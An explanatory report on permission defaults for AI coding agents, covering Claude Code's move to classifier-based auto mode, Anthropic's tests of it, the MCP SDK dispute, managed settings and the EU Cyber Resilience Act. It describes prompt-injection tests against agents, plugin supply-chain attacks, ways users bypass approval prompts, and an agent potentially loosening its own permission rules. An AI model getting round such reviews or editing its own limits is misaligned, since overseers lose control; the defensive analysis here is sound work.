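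Respondents may also misremember their settings or never have known them. An investigator could instead ask them to run a small program that prints the version and permission mode and sends nothing else. Unattended server deployments have nobody to answer a questionnaire, so companies could run the same program on their own machines, sample vendor-hosted, range-following and pinned deployments separately, and publish only the totals.

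## Changing a default as a maintainer

In the worked case, the maintainers of `agent-core` put a stricter default in an ordinary release and waited. They could instead have only advised users to change the setting, or gone further and removed the permissive value. Stronger measures usually reach more deployments, but they also break more programs and give more people a reason to work around them.

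The choice also depends on who makes the change. A library author controls only the library's releases and documentation. A vendor such as Anthropic may also run servers that its program connects to, and a registry or marketplace controls what people can install through it. The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Option | Library author | Vendor of a harness or service | Registry or marketplace |
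|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | In a new release, or as a notice on an old one | In the program or by e-mail | When someone installs |
| New default for new installs | Only through templates and setup tools | Yes | For new accounts |
| New default for everyone who never chose | In a new release | In a release or from its servers | Only for its own settings |
| Required explicit choice | In a new release | Yes | Can make authors declare permissions |
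| Removal of the option | In a new release | Yes | Can reject packages that use it |
| Forced update | No | If the program updates itself or needs the vendor's servers | If installed add-ons update automatically |
| Refusal to distribute | Can withdraw its own releases, within the registry's rules | In marketplaces that its program loads | Yes |

### Documentation and warnings

Adding advice to the documentation breaks nothing, but it reaches only the people who read it, and they can ignore it. AWS relied on documentation when it told developers not to use the toolkit's broad role in production.

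Even readers who want to follow advice may fail to turn it into a working setting. In the study of `CLAUDE.md` files, a language model matched written rules to Claude Code's controls. According to Yan, it repeatedly counted a match when a permission rule could block a command or file path mentioned in the text, even if the permission rule could not express the written rule's whole condition. A developer could easily make the same mistake. Maintainers can help by giving the exact line to copy and explaining what it doesn't cover.

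A warning appears where the software runs, so it reaches people who never open the documentation. But a warning that ships in a new release reaches only deployments that have updated, and the release could have changed the default for those instead. Warnings are therefore mainly useful for giving notice before a change. They can break builds that treat warnings as errors, and on an unattended server they may go into a log that nobody reads.

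On npm, a maintainer can warn people on old versions by marking a release as deprecated, which shows the maintainer's message to people when they install it. The warning can reach developers who pinned the old release, but only when they install it again.

### A new default

The mildest real change is to apply a new default only to new installs, as GitHub did with the Actions token. This breaks very little, because nothing in a new install depends on the old behavior, but it leaves existing deployments unchanged. In the worked case, all 512,000 deployments running under the old default would still be permissive after a year unless their users acted, compared with about 264,000 if the maintainers changed the default for everyone who had never chosen a setting.

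Unlike a vendor, who can tell new customers from old ones by their accounts, a library author usually cannot limit a stricter default to new projects, because the same release serves a project created today and one created in 2023. The nearest equivalent is to change the project template or setup command so that new projects start with a file containing the stricter value. Because each project then has its own copy of the setting, the maintainers' next change of default will not reach it.

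A maintainer can apply a new default to everyone who never chose a setting, which also changes existing deployments. GitHub did this with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026), generally available features that Copilot Business and Enterprise customers had left unconfigured were due to turn on from October 22, 2026. Administrators who wanted them off had to opt out before then. This change enabled features, but a vendor can use the same method to tighten or loosen permissions.

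The method works only if the software can distinguish a missing value from one that the user set. If the `agent-core` installer had written every default into a settings file, each deployment would look as if someone had chosen the old value, and the new default would reach none of them.

A stricter default can stop programs that run unattended. Their operators can set the old value explicitly or pin the old release. Dissatisfied users can fork an open-source framework, but they must then copy over later security fixes themselves. If an intermediate package starts passing the old value, the stricter default no longer applies to anyone downstream of it.

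### Required choices and removed options

Maintainers can also remove the default, so that the program refuses to run until someone sets a value. This breaks every deployment that never set one as soon as it updates. A library author would normally reserve such a change for a major version, and many dependents specify version ranges that exclude new major versions.

If the error message uses the permissive value as its example, many developers will probably paste it in just to clear the error, and later changes to the default won't affect their setting. Maintainers should therefore explain in the message what each value allows.

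Claude Code comes close to requiring a choice when it runs unattended, because it starts without one but can do little until the developer decides what to permit. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.302, runs started with `claude -p` or the Agent SDK use Manual mode if nobody has set a mode. The harness then denies every call that needs approval, unless the developer has supplied an allow rule, a hook or a function that approves it.

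Removing an option affects even the people who deliberately chose it. Maintainers can limit the damage by removing it from only one level of settings. In version 2.1.207, from July 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from reading auto mode's configuration from a project's local settings file, which is stored in the repository, but the same configuration still works in the settings file in the user's home folder. A downloaded repository can no longer adjust the automated reviewer, and users who relied on the old location only have to move a few lines.

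If the maintainers remove the permissive mode everywhere, users can stay on the last release that had it, fork the project, or write a small script that answers "yes" to every prompt. The script is a particular problem for anyone measuring the change, because the settings file will still show that the agent asks for approval.

Vendors can also narrow what an explicit setting covers without removing it. A *mod* is an add-on whose code runs inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code stopped prompting users on November 9, 2026 for tool calls that a mod makes itself, even if the user has written an ask rule for that tool. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. An unchanged settings file can therefore permit more after an update, and a survey of settings would miss this unless it also recorded the software version.

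### Forced updates and marketplace refusal

A library author cannot change the version in another project's lockfile and can at most withdraw the old release. On PyPI, maintainers can "yank" a release, after which installers skip it unless a project specifies that exact version. npm largely prevents maintainers from deleting a release that other packages depend on. In both cases, most pinned projects keep using the old release.

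A vendor can do more to move users to a new default. Customers of a hosted service can't keep an old version, and the vendor of a local program can make its servers reject versions below a minimum. Customers then get the new default quickly, but they also get every other change in the release, some of which may break their work. Users of a local program can block the updater, but if the program needs the vendor's servers, they may eventually have to switch products to avoid the update.

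*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. A plugin author can therefore deliver a safer setting to everyone who has the plugin, but an attacker who takes over the author's repository can push changes the same way. Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a plugin inherits all of the user's permissions, and that reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's original disclosure of September 17, 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all installed pinned plugins without verifying that the code matched the pin.

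A marketplace can refuse to distribute an add-on, such as a skill that pre-approves all shell commands. This would affect even authors who ignore advice, and it would protect people who would otherwise install the skill later. It would not change the copies already in people's repositories, and an author could still publish the skill elsewhere, perhaps in a less careful marketplace. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, 9 of 11 MCP registries accepted a malicious test entry from the company's researchers.

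Refusal is stronger if the harness enforces it too. Anthropic reports that since September 22, 2026, Claude Code has refused to add marketplaces whose names imitate reserved ones, and it stops loading any that users had already added. Since November 9, if an organisation declares a marketplace in its policy, users cannot add one of the same name from another source, and Claude Code reinstalls the marketplace's plugins from the declared source.

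### The August 2026 switch in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default. Anthropic introduced automated review on March 24 as a research preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it generally available on July 10. On August 7, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans a week later. Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) on August 14 that the change had begun. Team customers therefore had nearly five months to try automated review before it became their default, while Pro and Max users may have had only five weeks.

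In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules. It then approves most read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

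What happened to a user in August depended on what they had already set:

- Users who had never set a mode moved to auto mode and saw a notice.
- Users who had set a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.
- Users whose administrators had fixed a default for the organisation saw no change.

The first group probably included people who had kept the prompts on purpose, since Claude Code could not distinguish them from people who had never looked at the setting. Anyone who wanted the prompts back could switch to Manual with a keystroke or one line in a settings file.

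The switch also had a limited effect on the riskiest sessions. People who started Claude Code in bypass mode used a flag or an explicit setting, which a new default doesn't override. At most, the one-time question prompted some of them to reconsider.

The switch removed prompts for users who had been reading them, but it tightened permissions for others who had already silenced them. Nearly half of command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, so that the classifier checks the commands they would have let through. The rules stay in the file and apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

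Enterprise customers, users of Anthropic's programming interface and customers of cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock came later, so that administrators had time to review the change. In August, Anthropic planned to include them within a month. Version 2.1.283, which followed a release of September 24, did so. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation gave these starting modes for sessions in which no flag or settings file chose one:

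| Session | Starting mode |
|---|---|
| Interactive, version 2.1.283 or later, any plan or provider | Auto |
| Interactive, from 2.1.228 (2.1.233 on Windows) to 2.1.282, on Pro, Max, Ultra or Team | Auto |
| Interactive, same versions, on other plans or providers | Manual |
| Interactive, older versions | Manual |
| Interactive, organisation configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Manual |
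| Unattended, version 2.1.302 or later | Manual |
| Auto mode unavailable, for example because the model does not support it | Manual |

"Interactive" here means sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Anthropic has finished the rollout for these, apart from the exceptions in the table, but not for its other products. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an e-mail before their organisations switched.

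The version numbers show that even a vendor faces update lag. A Pro plan user who had blocked updates since July would still start in Manual.

### What Anthropic's tests measured

Anthropic published several tests to support the switch. For the largest, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permissions.

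The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

About one dangerous command in ten got past both the testers and the classifier. Asking the testers as well would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

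The testers were working in a test environment, though, and had no code of their own to lose. Developers may look more closely at a command that would delete their own project. On the other hand, people who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual. Either effect would have to be very strong to close such a large gap, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their daily work.

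The study also doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe commands. Anthropic reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block. If that is typical, auto mode interrupts people far less than Manual, and more of them will probably keep it.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a production database would be a 7. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4 percent under auto mode.

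These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the monitoring flagged 10 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 10,000. Auto mode has the higher overall rate of serious harm whenever its sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

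Two other organisations took part in further tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier in response, reducing its miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks used as evidence, so the classifier had not simply learned the examples.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios in which text from an outside source tries to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In bypass mode, an average of 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is about 2 in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks even without auto mode, this test is weak evidence of how much auto mode adds. The effect of automated review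 is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Codex, attacks on it succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's own automated reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

Anthropic ran two of these tests, commissioned the one by Trajectory Labs and worked with Apollo on the other, so none of them is independent. *Let the Agent Do It?* provides outside support for the finding that people approve too much, since participants in its experiment also approved most of the actions that overreached. Claims about the classifier's performance rest on Anthropic's evidence. The best check would be for an outside group to randomly assign developers working on their own projects to one mode or the other, then count both the harmful actions that ran and the safe ones that the system blocked.

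The tests are good evidence that auto mode protects a typical user better than the prompts did, but weaker evidence that it does so for someone who reads each request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions on high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The dispute over launching MCP servers

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default within a week because it controls the program. In April 2026, OX Security asked Anthropic to change the official SDKs for MCP, a protocol Anthropic created. But those SDKs are libraries, so other developers decide when to update them.

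An application can connect to an MCP server on the same machine by passing the SDK a command that starts the server. The SDK runs the command and, by default, does not restrict what it can be. OX objected that some applications let outside input influence the command, which could let an outsider run code on the machine. It wanted the SDKs to launch either only commands from a permitted list or only servers listed in advance in a manifest file.

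According to OX Security, the affected software had more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 servers were publicly accessible, and up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable in total. Anthropic declined to change the design. OX reports that Anthropic called the behavior expected and a secure default, and said developers were responsible for checking the input.

OX's best argument is that one change in a few SDKs could replace hundreds of separate repairs. It counted more than 200 affected open-source projects, and many of their developers may not realise that a configuration field can start any program. OX made over 30 disclosures to individual projects. Its table of ten downstream products lists three as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), one as having a warning and six only as reported. A safe default in the SDK would also protect applications whose developers never hear about the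 problem.

Anthropic also has a good argument. This function exists to start a program, and the application's developer can know whether a command came from the machine's owner or a stranger, but the SDK cannot. People write MCP servers in many languages and start them in many ways, so a short list of permitted commands would break legitimate servers. A list long enough to avoid that would have to include general tools such as Python and npm, which can run almost any code. Upsonic, one of the ten products in OX's table, already had a list of permitted commands, and the researchers found a way past it.

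The manifest is the better of OX's two proposals because it would stop outside input from adding a new command while the application is running. But it would break applications that let users add servers through a settings page, unless their developers found a safe way to update the manifest.

OX's download counts don't measure deployments, and its figure of 200,000 is an upper limit. The behavior is dangerous only where untrusted input can reach the command. OX's claim that a change in the SDKs would protect every downstream project "instantly" is also too strong, because a new release would have to pass through the same version ranges, lockfiles and deployments as any other.

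Three of the ten products had patches when OX published, which is a poor result for an approach that depends on each developer. Some of the others may have fixed the problem since. Developers can fix it without a change to the SDK, as those three did.

Requiring an explicit choice would address much of both arguments. The SDK could refuse to start a server until the developer either supplies a list of permitted commands or states that any command is acceptable. The developer, who knows where the input comes from, would still make the decision but could no longer make it by accident. However, every application using this function would need an edit when it updates the SDK, and some developers would accept any command just to get their program working again.

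### Managed settings and how they fail

An organisation can set the default it wants without waiting for a vendor or library author. *Managed settings* are settings that administrators deploy to every user. *Claude Code COMPLETE* (Soldani, 2026), a handbook that Soldani checked against the documentation on November 12, explains that in Claude Code they outrank all other settings, including command-line flags. Administrators can use them to fix the starting mode or turn auto mode off. They can also loosen permissions. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings before August to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

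One way managed settings can fail is that a session starts before the organisation's policy has loaded from the server. Since November 3, Claude Code's desktop app has shown a notice when this happens. Claude Code Digest (2026) describes a stricter option, `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which prevents Claude Code from starting until it has fetched the settings. The organisation's developers then never work without its current policy, but a network failure will stop all of them from using Claude Code.

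A program may also be unable to read a policy. On Windows, Claude Code can take settings from locations that only an administrator can edit and from ones that the user can edit. On September 24, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that an invalid administrator policy still blocks the settings in the user's locations. Without this protection, an administrator's typo could let the user's settings take effect.

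A user might also alter the copy of the policy stored on their machine. Since October 31, Claude Code has rejected a stored copy that fails verification. It also asks before its own file tools edit that copy, which makes it harder for the agent to loosen its own rules.

The hardest failure to notice is a policy that loads but does not do what its author intended. The first edition of Soldani's handbook included a sample company policy with two such mistakes. It set the key that restricts plugin marketplaces to `true`, a value the key does not accept, and it turned on a restriction on MCP servers without listing which servers to allow. Soldani corrected both in the November edition. Companies that copied the sample before then still have the faulty version, unless someone has noticed.

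Before version 2.1.251, a session already running in auto mode stayed in it after an administrator turned the mode off. In current versions, the session leaves auto mode as soon as the new setting reaches it.

Administrators should therefore check what their settings do on ordinary machines. Since September 17, Claude Code has been able to log which managed settings each session loaded and where they came from. The log shows whether the policy arrived, but not whether it works. To test that, an administrator can ask the agent to run a harmless command that the policy forbids, both in a new session and in one that was open before the policy changed.

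## Legal duties and standards for those who set defaults

An agent framework's maintainers, a company that builds on the framework and a customer who configures the company's product can all influence the same permission setting. If the agent then deletes a database without asking, it may be unclear who is responsible. The most relevant law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, which sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of its duties fall on the *manufacturer*, the person or company that markets a product under its own name. The CRA places no duties on volunteers who publish a free framework without monetising it, or on customers who change a setting on their own copy.

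### What manufacturers owe

Under the CRA, a manufacturer must supply a product with "a secure by default configuration" and let the user reset it to its original state. The manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. A company that builds a custom agent for one bank could therefore agree with the bank that the agent runs commands without asking.

The CRA doesn't list secure settings. The manufacturer has to assess the product's risks, decide how the requirement applies and document the reasons. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets the law. According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers must judge risks against the level of security the law requires, not against their own risk tolerance or costs. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects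 the authorities that enforce the CRA to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

A manufacturer must also limit the ways an attacker can reach the product and protect its configuration from changes the user has not authorised. An agent that could loosen its own permission file without the user's consent would be hard to reconcile with the second requirement. Breaching these requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

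The manufacturer must also exercise due diligence over components from other people, including free software. The CRA suggests several checks:

- whether the component has a CE marking, which declares that it meets EU requirements
- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

Only the tests would normally reveal a permissive default, since vulnerability databases don't list settings that work as designed.

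Manufacturers must also draw up a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, but the list has to cover only the top-level dependencies. The list for `ticket-bot` would have to include `mail-agent` but could omit `agent-core`. A company could therefore meet this CRA requirement and still not know which framework supplies its permission default.

After the sale, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for at least five years or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, it must release security updates separately from new features and, where applicable, install them automatically unless the user opts out. A stricter permission default delivered this way could reach users much sooner than one bundled into an ordinary release.

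### Free software and its stewards

The CRA covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it excludes free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise. People who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties under it. Hosting a package in a registry is not in itself a commercial supply, so npm and PyPI do not become responsible for a framework's default just by distributing the framework.

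According to Orrick, the Commission treats free software as a commercial product if its makers charge for it or use it to make money from something else. Neither a donation link nor the option to buy support separately makes it commercial on its own. But the CRA's introduction treats charging more than cost for support as a possible sign of commercial activity.

The CRA creates a category between manufacturers and volunteers called the *open-source software steward*. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. It must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents, but it has no duty to make the software's default settings secure. The European Commission confirms that stewards do not face administrative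 fines. The regulation's original wording exposed them to the highest tier of fines, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) corrected that wording.

Orrick reports that a company offering both free and paid versions of its open-source software has a steward's duties for the free version. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

### When each part applies

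| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules on the bodies that assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, even for products already on the market |
| December 11, 2027 | Everything else, including secure defaults, due diligence over components and stewards' duties |

In December 2026, manufacturers therefore have to report attacks but do not yet have to ship a secure default. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain what users can do about it. If the problem involves a permission default, this could alert people who would never have looked at the setting.

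Related legislation has not changed the CRA's secure-by-default requirement. In December 2025, the Commission adopted rules on when authorities may delay passing on a report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 supplementing Cyber Resilience Act*. A provision aligning the EU's AI Act with the CRA took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, but it amends the AI Act rather than the CRA. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked in February for the CRA's dates to depend on when technical standards are ready. On September 8, Orrick still gave December 11, 2027 as the main date.

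Under the law, only the reporting duty applies to a product that is on the market before December 11, 2027, until someone *substantially modifies* it by changing its intended purpose or affecting its compliance with the security requirements. According to Orrick, later downloads of the same version do not count as new products. A customer could therefore install an agent for the first time in 2029 and receive a default that the secure-by-default requirement has never covered.

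This gap should shrink fairly quickly for agents, because the CRA treats many new features as substantial modifications if they increase the risk. But Orrick adds that a manufacturer that modifies an older product does not have to bring all of it into compliance. An old permission default could remain if the modification does not affect it.

An update that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification, so a manufacturer can tighten a default without a new compliance assessment. Loosening a default may require one if it increases the risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

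### Who owes what in one chain

Suppose volunteers publish `agent-core` for free, and by default it lets agents run shell commands without asking. A company builds `ticket-bot` on `agent-core` and starts selling it in the EU in 2028 as a program that customers install. The company sets `ticket-bot` to ask before each command, and one customer turns the prompts off.

| Party | Duties under the CRA | Maximum fine |
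|---|---|---|
| Volunteers behind `agent-core` | None | None |
| A foundation, if one sustains `agent-core` | Security policy, cooperation, some reporting | None |
| The company that sells `ticket-bot` | Secure default, risk assessment, due diligence, updates, reporting | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| The customer | None for changing a setting on its own copy | None |

If the company had kept the framework's default, it could not have shifted responsibility to the volunteers. According to Orrick, a manufacturer is not responsible for whether a free component complies on its own, but the manufacturer's own product must comply in full. The company can usually comply by adding one explicit setting, without waiting for a new release of `agent-core`.

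The risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable use, so the company also has to consider customers who turn off the prompts. A manufacturer could hardly call this unforeseeable when 62 percent of Claude Code users have bypassed the prompts or silenced one for a shell command. The company's instructions must warn of foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks, but the CRA does not expressly require the company to remove the option to turn off the prompts.

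The customer's position changes if it passes the product on. A consultancy that sells `ticket-bot` to its own clients with the prompts turned off may have substantially modified the product. If so, it becomes the manufacturer of the part it changed, or of the whole product if the change affects the security of the whole.

The CRA refers to a separate EU directive on product liability, which requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by a lack of safety in their products even if they were not at fault. A court would still have to decide how much of the damage came from the product and how much from the customer's decision to turn off the prompts. A contract or data protection law may also make the customer responsible for what its agent does.

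### Where the law is unclear or does not reach

The company's duties depend on where `ticket-bot` runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the CRA covers software that users install but not software that they only access remotely. If the company hosted the agent on its own servers and customers used it through a browser, the secure-by-default requirement would not apply. If customers install the program, the requirement also covers any of the manufacturer's servers that the program needs to perform one of its functions. That could well include a server that supplies an installed harness with its permission mode.

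The CRA also has little effect on businesses that build agents for themselves. If a retailer uses `agent-core` to make an agent for its own staff, nobody in that chain has a duty to set a secure default, because the retailer doesn't supply a product to anyone and the volunteers have no duties.

These exclusions could cover most of a framework's deployments. In the worked case, 512,000 deployments kept the permissive default, and vendors hosted 153,600 of them. Assuming half of the other 358,400 were commercial products customers had installed, the requirement would apply to 179,200 deployments, or 35 percent of the 512,000, even if every deployment were in the EU. Existing products would be exempt at first.

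Companies that give away a framework and charge for the model it calls are harder to classify. The CRA counts software as commercial if its maker uses it as a platform to monetise other services, but it also describes stewards as including organisations that publish free software "in a business context". Depending on which description applies, such a company could have to provide a secure default or face a large fine, or it could only need a security policy, with no risk of a fine.

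It is also unclear what a secure default is for an agent. Products that meet an official *harmonised standard* are presumed to comply with the CRA, but Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, reported on September 13 that the EU had not yet published any for it. Asking before every command may not be the safest choice, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A manufacturer could reasonably argue for automated review or a sandbox instead. Most makers of agents will probably be able to assess their own compliance, because the CRA's list of products that need stricter assessment includes browsers and smart-home assistants but not agents in general.

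A permissive default may count as a vulnerability under the CRA, which defines one as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. That definition is broad enough to include a setting that lets malicious text trigger shell commands. If it applies, a company that finds the problem in `agent-core` must report it to the volunteers, fix it in its own product and share any fix it writes. If the setting is only a design choice, the company still owes its customers a secure default but doesn't have to tell the volunteers about the problem.

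### Standards and advice in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

At the launch, NIST was already taking responses to a request for information on agent security until March 9, and comments on a concept paper about the identity and authorization of agents until April 2. It also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what prevents particular sectors from adopting AI, and promised research and guidelines in the following months. The concept paper is more relevant to permission defaults because authorization determines what an agent may do with a person's accounts.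 Neither document requires vendors to choose a particular default, since a consultation imposes no duties.

Voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury advises institutions to take part early, before the standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions. Once they do, a vendor might have to meet the standards to sell an agent to a government department or a bank, even if no statute mentions them.

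The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partner agencies gave more direct advice about defaults in their 2023 secure-by-design guidance, which is also voluntary. They ask manufacturers to ship products with important protections turned on by default, at no extra charge, and to warn customers that loosening a setting increases their risk. They also recommend replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to secure a product, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing its settings. AWS's starter toolkit did the opposite when it created a role with broad permissions and left developers to narrow them before production.

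### Whether the duty belongs upstream

The main argument for placing the duty on framework maintainers is that one change upstream can replace many separate repairs, as OX Security argued about the MCP SDKs. An upstream duty would also help the retailer that builds its own agent, which the CRA leaves without a protected default.

A law can make maintainers publish a release with stricter permission defaults, but it cannot make others install it. A duty on the company that sells the product works even if the company has pinned an old version of the framework, because the company can set the permissions itself.

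Companies also know more than maintainers about how people will use the agent. The maintainers of `agent-core` cannot tell whether a deployment runs in an empty container or has access to a hospital's records, and the right default may differ between the two. A company that sells an agent to hospitals knows which case applies, and it has revenue to pay for testing. The operator knows even more, including which credentials the agent holds, but may have no security staff and usually can't inspect the product's code.

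The CRA's decision to put the main duty on the seller is therefore reasonable for commercial products, but it does little for hosted agents or for agents that businesses build for themselves. Extending a manufacturer's duties to volunteers would close part of that gap, but it could also reduce the supply of free frameworks. Critics of the CRA's original draft warned that it could deter developers from releasing their work, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

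Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "commercial activity". Fermigier thinks the final law and the Commission's guidance settled it in a way that spares individual contributors and projects that do not make money. Many developers may not know this. *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation that 66 percent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the compliance deadline and unready for it. This lack of awareness may not matter for a volunteer with no duties, but it matters more for a maintainer who sells a paid edition without realising that this makes them a manufacturer.

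Volunteer maintainers may also face more work, because companies need evidence for their due diligence and the maintainers are the obvious people to ask. The CRA does not oblige unpaid maintainers to answer, but it allows the Commission to set up voluntary *security attestations*, in which someone assesses a free software project against some or all of the CRA's requirements. Companies that use the project can pay for the assessment.

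The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, wants these attestations to remain strictly voluntary. It also wants basic documents to be free for maintainers and final responsibility to stay with manufacturers. No attestation scheme existed by mid-September 2026. If a future scheme covers permission defaults, one company could pay for a single review of `agent-core` that every other company using it could read.
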